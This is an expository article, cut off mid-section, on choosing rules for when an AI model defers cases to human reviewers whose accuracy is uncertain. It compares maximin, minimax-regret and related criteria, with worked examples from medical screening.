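# Deferring to human reviewers of uncertain accuracy: minimax and robust methods

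## What a deferral rule assumes about its reviewer

A deferral rule decides, for each case, whether an AI model answers or passes the case to a human reviewer, whose answer is then final. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, give the example of content moderation, in which an algorithm filters out posts that are easy to recognize as inappropriate and human moderators judge the rest. Such a rule helps only if the reviewer does better than the model on the cases passed to them. The rule's designers have to estimate whether this is true, and their estimate may be wrong or out of date. Minimax and robust methods therefore choose a rule that performs acceptably with every reviewer in a stated range, including the worst one.

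*AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis* (2026) reports a Spanish breast cancer screening trial with 31,301 women. Mammograms that an AI system rated low-risk counted as normal without any human reading, and two radiologists read each of the others with AI support. Compared with double reading of every mammogram, this cut the radiologists' workload by 63.6% and raised detection from 6.3 to 7.3 cancers per 1,000 women. It also raised the recall rate, the share of women called back for further tests, by a relative 14.8%. *Hybrid AI Approach With Uncertainty Quantification for Mammography Reading*, in The ASCO Post, describes a test of a similar design on 41,469 past exams from the Dutch screening programme. Radiologists read only the exams on which the model was not confident, and the model's decision stood for the rest.

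Both designs route cases by the model's output alone, which is called rejection learning. In *Predict Responsibly*, Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) argued that the rule should also depend on who receives the rejected cases, an approach they named learning to defer. Their example is a model that detects melanoma but is poor at recognizing the non-pigmented kind. Rejection learning passes those cases to the doctor, even if the doctor is worse at them than the model and the patient would be better off with the model's uncertain answer. Madras and colleagues also proved that rejection learning is the special case of learning to defer in which the reviewer's loss is the same on every example, so a rule based on model confidence alone assumes that the reviewer is equally good on every case.

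### The best rule when the accuracies are known

Take a model that looks for pneumonia on chest X-rays alongside a radiologist, the setting that Mozannar, Lang and colleagues (2023) use in *Who Should Predict?*. Sort the X-rays into groups. Let $w_g$ be the share of all cases that fall in group $g$, $m_g$ the model's accuracy on that group and $h_g$ the reviewer's. Let $r_g$ equal 1 if the rule defers the group and 0 if the model answers. Team accuracy, the share of all cases that end with a correct answer, is then

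$$A(r,h)=\sum_g w_g\,\big[(1-r_g)\,m_g+r_g\,h_g\big].$$

Each group contributes its weight times the accuracy of whoever answers it. Some invented figures make this concrete:

| Group of X-rays | Share of cases | Model's accuracy | Reviewer's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear films | 70% | 97% | 94% |
| Subtle findings | 20% | 75% | 88% |
| Blurred films | 10% | 70% | 60% |

The model alone would get 89.9% of cases right, and the reviewer alone 89.4%. A rule that defers only the subtle findings would get 92.5% right, the best possible with these figures. A confidence-based rule would also defer the blurred films, because the model is weakest on them, and would get 91.5% right.

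The last column of the table gives the reviewer's error profile, which is their accuracy on each kind of input. Overall accuracy is not enough to choose a deferral rule. A second reviewer who scores 89.4% on every group has the same overall accuracy as the first, but the best rule for this second reviewer also defers the blurred films, and the team reaches 94.7%.

The same comparison works for single inputs in place of groups. Mozannar and Sontag proved that, when only errors count, the best rule defers an input $x$ exactly when

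$$P(\text{reviewer is right}\mid x)\;\ge\;\max_y P(Y=y\mid x).$$

The right-hand side is the probability of the most likely label given the input $x$, which is also the probability that an ideal model is right. For a real, imperfect model, the model's own accuracy on $x$ replaces it. A tailored rule is one optimized in this way for one assumed error profile.

A person can outperform an ideal model only by using information the model lacks. If an X-ray leaves a 70% chance of pneumonia, the best answer to that X-ray is right 70% of the time, and a radiologist who sees only the film can at most match it. Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration*, give the example of a doctor who has cared for a patient for years, and Madras and colleagues give that of a doctor who can order extra tests. With such knowledge, the radiologist might be right on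 90% of films that look just like this one.

The deferral rule does not have access to that information either, so it has to use the reviewer's average accuracy over all patients whose recorded data look alike. Nalisnick and colleagues prove that a good rule needs probability estimates fine-grained enough to identify where each party is more accurate, and that such estimates are unattainable when the reviewer relies on information the system cannot observe. They also remark that delegation should not require a full description of how every team member behaves, because a system that had one could make the predictions itself.

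### Learning the rule from data

In practice neither side of the inequality is known, and learning to defer means training the rule on past cases. The number of team errors is too hard to minimize directly. Under a standard assumption of complexity theory, Mozannar and colleagues showed that no efficient algorithm is guaranteed to find a linear classifier and a linear deferral rule that together do noticeably better than a coin flip, even when a pair that makes no errors exists. Researchers therefore train on a surrogate loss, a smooth function that stands in for the error count.

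Mozannar and Sontag's surrogate loss adds one output, "defer", to a classifier's usual outputs, one per label. The network turns its scores into shares $p$ that sum to one. For a past case with true label $y$ and reviewer's answer $m$, the loss is

$$-\log p_y\;-\;\mathbb{1}[m=y]\,\log p_{\text{defer}}.$$

The first term raises the share of the true label, and the second raises the share of "defer" only on cases the reviewer got right. At the minimum, each label's share is proportional to its probability, and the share of "defer" is proportional to the reviewer's chance of being right. Picking the largest output therefore reproduces the optimal rule.

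This method trains the model and the rule together, which can help considerably when the model is simple. Mozannar and Sontag describe a population with two groups, one of which the expert classifies perfectly. A linear classifier trained alone to fit both groups separates the classes in neither. Trained together with the rule, it can defer on the expert's group and fit the other well. The system then depends on that particular expert, because the model never learned the expert's group and can't classify it reliably if a weaker reviewer takes over.

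### How the estimate of the reviewer goes wrong

The training data have three parts, which Google researchers list in *Enhancing diagnostic accuracy of medical AI systems via selective deferral to clinicians* as the model's predictions on a separate set of images, clinicians' diagnoses of the same images, and the true disease labels. Mozannar and colleagues stress that the reviewer's answer is distinct from the true label, even when both come from people. In their X-ray example, the label could be a consensus of three or more radiologists, while the reviewer is a single radiologist who took no part in it. From these data, one can count how often the reviewer was right in each group, or fit a second model that predicts from the input whether the reviewer will be right.

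If the estimate of a reviewer's accuracy is wrong, deferral can make the team less accurate than the model alone. Suppose the reviewer in the table gets only 70% of the subtle findings right, not 88%. The tailored rule still defers those findings, and team accuracy drops to 88.9%, one percentage point below the model's accuracy without a reviewer.

Training cases are scarce because each needs both a human answer and a trustworthy label. If the 88% came from 44 correct answers on 50 films, a standard 95% interval for the true figure runs from about 76% to 94%. The uncertainty is worse for rare conditions. The 41,469 Dutch exams contained 332 cancers found at screening and 34 that surfaced between screening rounds, so less than 1% of the exams can help estimate how often readers miss a cancer, and an estimate for any single reader would rest on even fewer cases.

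The reviewer on duty may also be someone other than the one in the data. Madras and colleagues hoped that common patterns in human decisions would let a rule trained on some decision-makers carry over to others. But radiologists differ a great deal. In *Association between Radiologists' Experience and Accuracy in Interpreting Screening Mammograms*, 28 radiologists read the same 200 mammograms. Their sensitivity, the share of cancers they caught, ranged from 63% to 97%, and their specificity, the share of healthy women they correctly cleared, from 34% to 85%. Those who did not routinely read mammograms caught about as many cancers on average as those who did (84% against 85%) but cleared fewer healthy women (56% against 66%). A rule built on the routine readers' accuracy would thus be about right for the others when a woman has cancer, but would overestimate their accuracy when she is healthy.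 *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) describes methods that adapt to an unseen reviewer from a handful of cases that person has labelled, but estimates from so few cases again have wide intervals.

Even one reviewer's accuracy can change within a day, and studies disagree on whether it rises or falls. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a workshop study of 197 radiologists whose specificity fell from 82.74% in the early morning to 71.70% in the late morning. *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* (Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2024) covers routine English screening, where 360 experts read the mammograms of more than a million women. Over a session of up to 200 cases, these experts caught as many cancers as at the start and raised fewer false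 alarms, so a designer who assumed that reviewers get worse as they tire would have been wrong there. The English study deserves more weight for breast screening because it is far larger and covered real clinical work, but its readers chose their own pace and breaks, which not every workplace allows.

Finally, the mix of cases can change. If only the group weights $w_g$ shift, team accuracy changes but the best rule stays the same. If the accuracies shift too, the best rule can change. In *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, researchers slipped extra cancer cases into the normal workload of a 14-radiologist practice, where about 1% of exams then showed cancer. Radiologists missed a larger share of the cancers there than in a laboratory test in which cancer was common. A deferral rule itself changes the mix. Once an AI system has removed the low-risk mammograms, cancer is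 more common among those that remain, and earlier accuracy figures may no longer apply. The higher recall rate in the Spanish trial is consistent with this, but the radiologists there also had AI support, and the trial does not separate the two effects. The model's own figures can also stop applying. When a dozen National Health Service sites in Britain tried Google's mammography system, the data differed enough from the earlier data that the system needed new thresholds, according to *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*.

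### Uncertainty sets and four ways to choose a rule

With fifty films, a designer may not be able to tell whether the reviewer's accuracy on subtle findings is 80% or 90%, but can be very confident that it isn't 50%. An uncertainty set represents this partial knowledge as the collection of error profiles that the rule must guard against. It is called a box set if each accuracy can vary within its own interval independently of the others. An uncertainty set can also consist of data distributions, when the mix of cases is uncertain, or of altered versions of an input, when someone may have tampered with it.

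A rule that does well with one error profile in the uncertainty set $U$ may do badly with another, so choosing a rule also requires a criterion, and four are in use. As before, $A(r,h)$ is the team accuracy of rule $r$ with a reviewer whose error profile is $h$.

- Highest worst-case accuracy: the maximin rule makes $\min_{h\in U}A(r,h)$, the lowest team accuracy over the set, as high as possible. The statistician Abraham Wald built his theory of statistical decisions around this criterion in the 1940s, in terms of losses, which is why it also goes by the name minimax.
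- Lowest worst-case regret: regret is the accuracy lost compared with the best rule for the reviewer who is actually present, $\max_{r'}A(r',h)-A(r,h)$, and the minimax regret rule makes the largest regret over $U$ as small as possible. Leonard Savage, also a statistician, proposed it in 1951 in a review of Wald's work.
- Best average under a prior: a designer who can say how probable each profile is puts a probability distribution, the prior, on $U$ and picks the rule with the highest average team accuracy. With fixed group weights and a fixed model, this is the tailored rule for the average profile, so it offers no special protection against the bad ones.
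- Guaranteed improvement over a baseline: the designer names a fallback $r_0$, such as letting the model answer everything, and accepts only rules with $A(r,h)\ge A(r_0,h)$ for every $h$ in $U$. Nalisnick and colleagues mention a stricter demand of this type, that the team should never do worse than its best member.

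## Maximizing worst-case accuracy over a set of possible reviewers

With inputs sorted into groups, the maximin rule, which has the highest guaranteed team accuracy, is the solution of

$$\max_{r}\;\min_{h\in U}\;\sum_g w_g\big[(1-r_g)\,m_g+r_g\,h_g\big].$$

The designer treats the group shares $w_g$ and the model's accuracies $m_g$ as known, so only the reviewer's accuracies $h_g$ vary. The solution depends heavily on how the designer describes the reviewers in $U$. Different descriptions of the same two people can lead to a rule that defers nothing or one that defers everything.

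### A separate interval for each group

In a box set, the reviewer's accuracy on each group $g$ varies independently between a lower bound $\ell_g$ and an upper bound $u_g$. Team accuracy contains $h_g$ with the factor $w_g r_g$, which is never negative, so a lower $h_g$ either reduces team accuracy or leaves it unchanged. This holds for every rule. The worst reviewer in the box therefore sits at the lower bound on every group, and the problem becomes

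$$\max_r\;\sum_g w_g\big[m_g+r_g(\ell_g-m_g)\big].$$

Each group now has its own term, and deferring the group raises that term exactly when $\ell_g>m_g$. The maximin rule for a box set therefore defers a group only when the reviewer's lower bound for that group exceeds the model's accuracy, regardless of the upper bound.

In the X-ray example, the reviewer's interval for subtle findings starts at about 76%, one point above the model's accuracy. The maximin rule therefore defers these films to the reviewer and guarantees a team accuracy of 90.1%, against 89.9% for the model alone. If the reviewer had answered 43 of 50 correctly instead of 44, the interval would start at about 74% and the rule would leave the films to the model, even though the reviewer's estimated accuracy would still be 86%, well above the model's.

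*The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice* (2022) proves a similar result for algorithms that recommend actions to a person over a series of decisions. The person follows each recommendation with some probability and otherwise does what they would have done without it. If the designer knows only an interval for that probability, the policy that is optimal at the interval's lower end has the best worst case. In both problems, the designer needs only a valid lower bound, which is easier to obtain than an accurate estimate.

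Often a designer has only one lower bound $\ell$ on the reviewer's accuracy, such as "at least 85% on any kind of case". The rule is then to defer whenever $m_g<\ell$. This is a threshold on the model's confidence, provided the confidence is calibrated, meaning that answers given with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. The maximin problem allows the reviewer to be a specialist, but the designer doesn't know in what, so the rule is the same as for a designer who believes the reviewer is equally good at everything.

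When errors have unequal costs, the lower bound also replaces the reviewer's accuracy, and it can matter far more. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026) considers a model that predicts from weather and river flow whether the Columbia River is above 18°C, which can harm salmon. In the paper's main scenario, a missed warm day costs 100 units, a false alarm 3 and an expert review 1. With a perfect reviewer, the lowest-cost policy reviews a day that the model calls safe if the chance of error exceeds 1%, and a day that it calls dangerous if that chance exceeds 33%. The paper's cost formula also covers imperfect reviewers, and putting a worst-case accuracy of 95% into it raises the threshold for "safe" days only to about 1.2%. But "dangerous" days no longer qualify for review at all, because the reviewer might overrule a correct alarm. Reviewing any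 of them would require a guaranteed accuracy above 99%.

### Two reviewers with opposite strengths

Suppose a model is right on 80% of the cases in each of two equal-sized groups. One of two reviewers will be on duty, and the designer doesn't know which. Reviewer A is right on 95% of group 1 and 70% of group 2. Reviewer B is right on 70% of group 1 and 95% of group 2.

| Rule | Team accuracy with A | Team accuracy with B | Lower of the two |
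|---|---|---|---|
| Defer nothing | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Defer group 1 (tailored to A) | 87.5% | 75% | 75% |
| Defer group 2 (tailored to B) | 75% | 87.5% | 75% |
| Defer everything | 82.5% | 82.5% | 82.5% |

The smallest box that contains both reviewers runs from 70% to 95% on each group. Both lower bounds are below 80%, so the maximin rule for the box never defers, and the team scores 80%. If the uncertainty set is {A, B} instead, the maximin rule defers everything and scores 82.5% with either reviewer.

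The difference arises because the box includes a profile that neither reviewer has, with only 70% accuracy on each group, and the rule has to guard against it. The designer knows that each reviewer is highly accurate on at least one group, but a box can't represent this because it can't link low accuracy on one group to high accuracy on the other.

A joint set restricts the reviewer's accuracies in combination. The list {A, B} is a very small joint set, and a larger one contains every profile in the box whose average over the two groups is at least 82.5%. Deferring everything is the maximin rule for both sets. A designer often knows the average accuracy over the groups better than the accuracy on either one, because the average is estimated from all the labelled cases. The average is also enough to tell whether deferring everything beats the model alone. For a fixed set of deferred cases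 in their river data, Yu and colleagues calculated from the model's average accuracy that a reviewer would break even at about 93%, and the measured break-even point was between 90% and 95%.

The list is safe only if one reviewer handles both groups, or if the two reviewers split both groups in the same proportions. Suppose a scheduling system sends all of group 1 to B and all of group 2 to A. The team then gets 70% of deferred cases right, which is the profile that the list left out. A designer who can't rule this out should use the box.

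### Finding the rule for a longer list

For a list of $K$ profiles $h^1,\dots,h^K$, a linear program finds the maximin rule. Let $r_g$ now be the share of group $g$ that goes to the reviewer, with the cases picked at random, so that it can take any value from 0 to 1. The program is

$$\max_{r,\,t}\; t\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_g w_g\big[m_g+r_g(h^k_g-m_g)\big]\ge t\;\;\text{for } k=1,\dots,K,\qquad 0\le r_g\le 1.$$

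The variable $t$ is the guaranteed accuracy, and each possible reviewer adds one constraint. If the joint set is a continuous region with flat sides, we need constraints only for its corners, because team accuracy is linear in the profile and so reaches its minimum at a corner.

The same problem is also a game between the designer and an imagined opponent, whom decision theorists call nature. The designer picks a rule, and nature picks a probability $q_k$ for each reviewer so as to make the expected accuracy as low as possible. By the minimax theorem, it makes no difference who moves first:

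$$\max_r\min_k A(r,h^k)\;=\;\min_q\max_r\sum_k q_k\,A(r,h^k).$$

On the right-hand side, the designer knows the probabilities and can use the tailored rule for the average profile. Nature therefore chooses the mixture of reviewers that minimizes the accuracy of the tailored rule. In the example, let $q$ be the probability of A. The average reviewer is right on $70+25q$ percent of group 1 and $95-25q$ percent of group 2. For $q$ between 0.4 and 0.6, both figures are at least 80, so the designer defers everything and expects 82.5% accuracy. For any other $q$, the designer defers only one group and expects higher accuracy. The minimum is therefore 82.5%.

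A hand calculation can confirm this using a theorem that *Teaching decision theory proof strategies using a crowdsourcing problem* (2019) applies to combining experts' votes. Under the theorem, a rule is minimax if it is optimal for some prior and performs equally well in every case. Deferring everything is optimal when A and B are equally likely, and it scores 82.5% with both. Any other rule averages at most 82.5% over the two, so it must score 82.5% or less with at least one of them.

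A designer can also use the equation to check whether deferral can improve the guarantee at all. If some mixture of the profiles is no better than the model on any group, nature picks that mixture, and no rule has a higher guarantee than leaving everything to the model. If no such mixture exists, some deferral improves the guarantee. With a box set, deferral cannot improve the guarantee whenever every group's lower bound is at or below the model's accuracy on that group. *Learning Against Nature* (2026) describes the same difficulty for people who learn from data of unknown quality. Under a maximin criterion, nature would choose uninformative data, so the learner would ignore any data they received.

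### Related published methods

The derivation above applies standard decision theory to deferral and does not reproduce a published learning-to-defer algorithm. Methods that adapt to an unfamiliar reviewer from a few labelled cases try to learn how that reviewer performs instead of guarding against the worst case. *Learning to Defer to a Population* (Tailor, Patra and colleagues, 2024) takes this approach, as does *Expert-Agnostic Learning to Defer* (2025), which uses a Bayesian estimate of the expert's performance, including how uncertain that estimate is. Other papers use uncertainty sets for different unknowns. *Confounding-Robust Deferral Policy Learning* (Gao and Yin) uses them for factors missing from the records, and *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) uses them for the quality of the AI's predictions.

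*A Minimax Approach to Ad Hoc Teamwork* (Villin, Kleine Buening and Dimitrakakis, 2025) gives a maximin method over a list of partners for ad hoc teamwork, in which a software agent has to cooperate with partners it has never met. The agent trains by playing the game against nature in small steps. At each step, nature shifts probability towards the partners with whom the agent currently does worst, and the agent improves its play with the new mixture of partners.

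They first tested this on a three-round prisoner's dilemma with nine possible partners. The maximin agent had a higher worst score than an agent trained on an equal mixture of the nine (3.00 against 2.00) but a lower average (7.69 against 8.54). With 512 new partners who behaved much like the original nine, the maximin agent had a higher worst score (3.00 against 2.48) and a higher average (8.34 against 8.07).

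In a cooking game with unseen partners, the maximin agent's worst score was about twice the other agent's (66 against 34), and its average was higher too (196 against 151). This result is harder to interpret because the maximin agent also had the higher average with its training partners (267 against 210), which is what the other agent was trained to maximize. Part of the lead must therefore come from more successful training rather than from the maximin criterion. The partners in both games were programs, so neither experiment shows how well a list of profiles covers real people.

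In the prisoner's dilemma, nature concentrated on a partner who always defects, so the agent never learned what to do with one who cooperates. Villin and colleagues suggest that another policy could have had the same worst-case score and done better with other partners. The same problem can arise in deferral, where several rules can share the highest worst-case accuracy. A designer can then choose the one with the best average accuracy.

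### When reviewers have limited time

Reviewers can usually take only a limited share $b$ of cases, which adds the constraint $\sum_g w_g r_g\le b$ to the program. With a box set, the designer ranks the groups by $\ell_g-m_g$, the guaranteed gain per case, and defers from the top until the gain is no longer positive or the deferred share reaches $b$.

Yu and colleagues prove the same ranking rule for a reviewer of known accuracy, and their proof implies that each additional review saves no more than the one before. *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) studies systems in which a small model passes hard inputs to a larger one. It shows that, under mild conditions, a cap on deferrals has the same effect as a fixed penalty $c$ for each deferral, so an input goes to the larger model only if this raises the chance of a correct answer by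 more than $c$.

With a list of reviewers, a cap on deferrals can change which cases the rule defers as well as how many. Suppose the reviewer in the two-group example can take only half of all cases. Deferring one whole group would use up the cap and give 75% accuracy if the wrong reviewer is on duty, which is worse than not deferring. The maximin rule instead defers a random half of each group, which guarantees 81.25% accuracy.

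The guarantee takes a lot of reviewer time. Deferring 100 cases adds 2.5 guaranteed correct answers, compared with 15 when the designer knows that A is on duty and defers group 1. If the charge $c$ is more than 0.025, the maximin rule defers no cases.

The random split also makes the problem easier to solve. Charusaie and Samadi (2024) prove in *A Unifying Post-Processing Framework for Multi-Objective Learn-to-Defer Problems* that finding the best rule under a cap is NP-hard if the rule may not randomize, meaning that no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. As in the knapsack problem, groups of different sizes have to fit whole into a fixed amount of reviewer time. If the rule may defer part of a group, the task becomes a linear program. Charusaie and Samadi use a single known distribution of expert answers, but a list of profiles can be handled by adding one constraint per reviewer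 to this kind of linear program.

### The worst-served group is a different worst case

Research on fairness in deferral also uses the word minimax, but for a different problem. Keswani, Lease and Kenthapadi (2021), in *Towards Unbiased and Accurate Deferral to Multiple Experts*, train a classifier together with a deferral system that can consult several human experts on the same case. Their minimax version minimizes the largest loss over protected groups, such as speakers of different dialects, so the worst case is over the people whose posts are judged, not over possible reviewers. The method learns the experts' strengths from their past answers and treats them as known. Keswani and colleagues prove that, with two protected groups, minimax training never produces a larger gap in loss between the groups than ordinary training does.

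Keswani and colleagues tested the method on about 25,000 Twitter posts with 20 simulated experts, three quarters of whom were less accurate on posts in African-American English. The minimax version classified 98% of posts correctly, compared with 92% for ordinary joint training and 89% for the classifier alone. They then collected answers from 170 real annotators on 1,471 posts. Both versions reached 85%, with the same accuracy on each dialect, and the classifier alone reached 78%. Deferral clearly helped with real annotators, but the evidence that minimax training adds a further benefit comes only from the simulated experts. Keswani and colleagues note that they had few past answers from each annotator, which made it harder to tell the annotators apart.

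Protecting against the worst reviewer can leave one group badly served. In the two-reviewer example, deferring everything gives the team the highest guaranteed accuracy. But whichever reviewer is on duty, one group gets 70% accuracy, ten points less than the model would have given it. If the groups are dialects or patient populations, that may be unacceptable. A designer who wants a guarantee for every group with every reviewer must consider each group's lowest accuracy separately, which leads back to the box rule of deferring a group only if the reviewer's lower bound there exceeds the model's accuracy. The box rule lowers overall accuracy by 2.5 points, but it is not too cautious for this purpose.

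### If the worst reviewer is very unlikely

Critics of maximin rules object that the worst profile may be too improbable to be worth guarding against. Box sets are especially open to this objection because a box built from ten separate 95% intervals places its worst reviewer at the bottom of all ten at once. The true value falls below each interval about 2.5% of the time, so if the ten errors are independent, all ten true values fall below their intervals about once in $10^{16}$ cases. The errors may not be independent, since a poorly trained or exhausted reviewer can be worse at everything, but the box doesn't use any information about this.

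The usual reply is that the uncertainty set is meant to exclude such profiles, so a designer who finds the worst one absurd should remove it. Sturt (2026), in *The Value of Human Expertise*, develops a way to do this when the designer has only a vague sense of what is plausible. In Sturt's main example, a company selects products for a local store. Many models of customer demand fit the sales data, and some of them imply that the store's past selections were very poor. The store manager knows the local customers, so the company can reasonably drop those models, but it may not be able to quantify how good the past selections were. Sturt therefore computes a curve for each candidate selection, showing its guaranteed revenue under every possible assumption about how close to optimal the past selections were. In a small numerical example, dropping the implausible models turned an overly conservative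 problem into a useful one.

A designer of deferral rules could draw a similar curve of guaranteed accuracy against an assumed minimum for the reviewer's overall accuracy. In the two-group example, deferring every case guarantees exactly that minimum, so it is better than never deferring if the designer is confident that the reviewer gets more than 80% of cases right overall. This holds even if the designer doesn't know which cases the reviewer handles well.

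The reply is weaker for reviewers who are rare but do exist. Suppose B covers 5% of the cases. If the designer removes B from the list, the rule tailored to A scores 87.5% with A and 75% with B, or 86.9% on average. If B stays on the list, the maximin rule scores 82.5% with either reviewer. The tailored rule has the higher average whenever A covers more than 60% of the cases, but the maximin rule does not depend on these proportions. Villin and colleagues prefer maximin where performance must never fall below some level, and give surgery as an example.

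A designer with a less strict aim can use partial knowledge of the rota by restricting the uncertainty set to mixtures in which A covers at least 70% of the cases. The maximin rule then defers group 1 and guarantees an average accuracy of 83.75% across all shifts, though still only 75% on B's shifts.

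## Minimizing worst-case regret when the reviewer's accuracy is an interval

Suppose a model is right on 80% of the cases in a group, and the designer knows only that the reviewer's accuracy lies between 60% and 90%. The maximin rule never defers these cases, because 60% is below 80%. It would not defer them even if the upper bound were 99%, although the team might then give up 19 percentage points of accuracy. A designer who also wants to limit that loss can minimize the largest regret instead. Manski (2025), in *Econometrics for Credible Policy Choice under Uncertainty*, recommends this criterion because a decision with small maximum regret is close to the best one whatever the truth is.

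Anderson and Zachary (2022), in *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty*, give a second reason to prefer minimax regret, from infrastructure planning. If one scenario is a disaster whatever the planner does, a rule that minimizes the highest cost depends on that scenario alone, and it may give up large savings in other scenarios for a tiny improvement in that one. On random problems with three options and two equally likely scenarios, minimax regret had an average cost of 0.329, only about 4% below the 0.343 for minimax cost. Uniformly random costs are also a poor model of reviewers, so the argument for regret rests mainly on the reasoning rather than on this comparison.

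### Deriving the share of cases to defer

Let $a$ be the model's accuracy on the group and $h$ the reviewer's, which lies somewhere between $l$ and $u$, with $l<a<u$. The rule defers a randomly chosen share $r$ of the cases, so the team's accuracy on the group is $a+r(h-a)$. The best rule for a reviewer who is better than the model defers every case, and the best rule for a worse reviewer defers none. The regret is therefore

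$$R(r,h)=\begin{cases}(1-r)(h-a) & \text{if } h\ge a,\\ r(a-h) & \text{if } h<a.\end{cases}$$

With a better reviewer, the loss comes from the cases that the model kept. With a worse one, it comes from the cases that the rule deferred. Both losses grow with the distance between $h$ and $a$, so we need to check only the two ends of the interval:

$$\max_h R(r,h)=\max\{(1-r)(u-a),\; r(a-l)\}.$$

Deferring more cases lowers $(1-r)(u-a)$ and raises $r(a-l)$. The maximum is lowest where the two are equal, which gives

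$$r^*=\frac{u-a}{u-l},\qquad \text{largest regret}=\frac{(u-a)(a-l)}{u-l}.$$

With $l=0.60$, $u=0.90$ and $a=0.80$, the rule defers one third of the cases:

| Share deferred | Team accuracy if the reviewer is at 60% | Team accuracy if the reviewer is at 90% | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (maximin) | 80% | 80% | 0.10 |
| One third (minimax regret) | 73.3% | 83.3% | 0.067 |
| All | 60% | 90% | 0.20 |

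No other rule has a worst-case regret below 0.067. Suppose the reviewer's accuracy is 90% with probability two thirds and 60% with probability one third. Their average accuracy is 80%, the same as the model's, so every rule averages 80%. A designer who knew which reviewer was present would average 86.7%. Every rule therefore has an average regret of 6.7 points, and its worst-case regret must be at least as large as its average.

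The minimax regret rule reduces worst-case regret but lowers the team's guaranteed accuracy from 80% to 73.3%, so it is the wrong choice where accuracy must never fall below the model's own level.

The same formula appears in economics for choosing between an established treatment and a new one. In *Diversified Policy Choice with Partial Knowledge of Policy Effectiveness*, Manski (2009) assumes that a planner knows the results of the established treatment from experience but has only bounds for the new one. The model corresponds to the established treatment and the reviewer to the new one. Manski argues that giving everyone the same treatment avoids one type of error entirely but risks a massive error of the other type, whereas splitting people between the two treatments limits both.

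### How the share responds to what the designer knows

The maximin rule switches abruptly when the reviewer's lower bound crosses the model's accuracy, but the minimax regret rule changes gradually. In the X-ray example, when the reviewer gets 43 of the 50 test films right instead of 44, the maximin rule leaves every film with subtle findings to the model. The reviewer's accuracy interval is then about 74% to 93%, compared with 75% for the model, and the minimax regret rule still defers more than 90% of these films to the reviewer.

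If a designer must defer either every case in the group or none, the largest regret is $a-l$ for deferring them all and $u-a$ for deferring none. Deferring is therefore better only if the midpoint of the interval is above the model's accuracy. In the main example the midpoint is 75%, so the model keeps every case.

The model's accuracy may be uncertain too. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, gives the formula for two intervals. Applied to deferral, with model accuracy between $a_L$ and $a_U$, it is

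$$r^*=\frac{u-a_L}{(u-a_L)+(a_U-l)}.$$

If the model's accuracy lies between 78% and 82%, the rule defers 35% of cases instead of 33%, and its largest regret rises from 0.067 to 0.078.

With several groups and a box set, total regret is the weighted sum of the groups' regrets, so the designer can apply the formula to each group separately. For the box around reviewers A and B, each right on 95% of one group and 70% of the other, the minimax regret rule defers 60% of each group, and the team is right 81.5% of the time with either reviewer. This is between the 80% achieved by the maximin rule for the box and the 82.5% achievable with the list {A, B}.

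The disadvantage is that the designer now needs a trustworthy upper bound as well as a lower one. If nothing is known about the reviewer, then $l=0$ and $u=1$, and the share becomes $1-a$. *Inequality Sensitive Optimal Treatment Assignment* (2024) also reports this special case for medical treatments. With an 80% accurate model, the rule would send a fifth of all cases to this reviewer. If the reviewer were always wrong, team accuracy would drop to 64%.

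Anderson and Zachary make the same complaint about minimax rules in general, arguing that planners who use them to avoid arbitrary probabilities often end up relying on an equally arbitrary choice of a few scenarios. They show that when a decision consists of $n$ continuous quantities, at most $n+1$ scenarios determine the solution. Here the decision is the single number $r$, and the two scenarios are $l$ and $u$.

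### Randomized discretion for a biased agent

Randomization also lowers worst-case regret in a related problem from economic theory. In *Delegation without Priors*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) study a principal who has authority over a decision and an agent who has the information needed to make it. Their example is a company headquarters and a local manager who knows the market but favours larger investments than headquarters does. The agent observes a state $\theta$ between 0 and 1. The principal wants the action to equal $\theta$, the agent wants $\theta+b$, and the principal's loss is the squared distance between the action and $\theta$. The principal has no prior over the states and can only restrict which actions the agent can choose.

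If the principal fixes the permitted actions in advance, the lowest possible worst-case regret is $\min\{b^2,\,1/4\}$. Letting the agent choose any action from 0 to 1 gives a loss of at most $b^2$. Fixing the action at 1/2 gives a loss of at most 1/4, since the state is never more than 1/2 away. No compromise between the two helps, because any fixed set that lets the action respond to the state gives a loss of at least $b^2$ in some state.

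The principal can lower worst-case regret by drawing the permitted set at random. For $b=1/2$, both fixed policies have a worst-case regret of 0.25. Suppose the principal instead imposes the action 1/4 with probability one third and otherwise lets the agent choose any action from 1/2 to 1. The imposed action does badly in high states and the free choice in low ones, so mixing them lowers the worst-case regret to 3/16, or about 0.19.

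The best random mechanism has a worst-case regret of

$$b^2\Big(1-\tfrac12 e^{\,1-1/b}\Big)^2.$$

For $b=1/2$ this is about 0.167, a third less than under the best fixed set. The proportional gain is largest at this value of $b$ and falls to about 5% at $b=1/4$ and 7% at $b=3/4$. The mechanism always permits one low default action and forbids a range of actions just above it. Sometimes it also permits an interval of higher actions with random endpoints. Without the forbidden range, an agent in a low state would always choose an action slightly above the default.

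These numbers do not carry over to deferral, because the unknowns are different. In the model of He and colleagues, the principal knows the agent's bias but not the state. A designer of deferral rules sees the recorded part of each case but does not know how accurate the reviewer is. The agent also departs from the principal's wishes on purpose, whereas a reviewer tries to give the right answer and sometimes fails. An extension of their model, in which the principal knows only an upper bound on the bias, is closer to deferral. The best mechanism in that case is the one designed for that bound.

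The regret criterion also matters less in their result than in the interval problem. In their setting, a fully informed principal would lose nothing in any state, so regret equals loss, and minimizing the largest regret is the same as minimizing the largest loss. In the interval problem, the best achievable accuracy is 80% with a poor reviewer and 90% with a good one, so the two criteria disagree, and only minimax regret leads to a random split.

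### Computing the rule when no formula exists

For a list of $K$ reviewers, the linear program from the maximin problem needs only a small change. The designer first computes $A^*_k$, the accuracy of the rule tailored to reviewer $k$, and then solves

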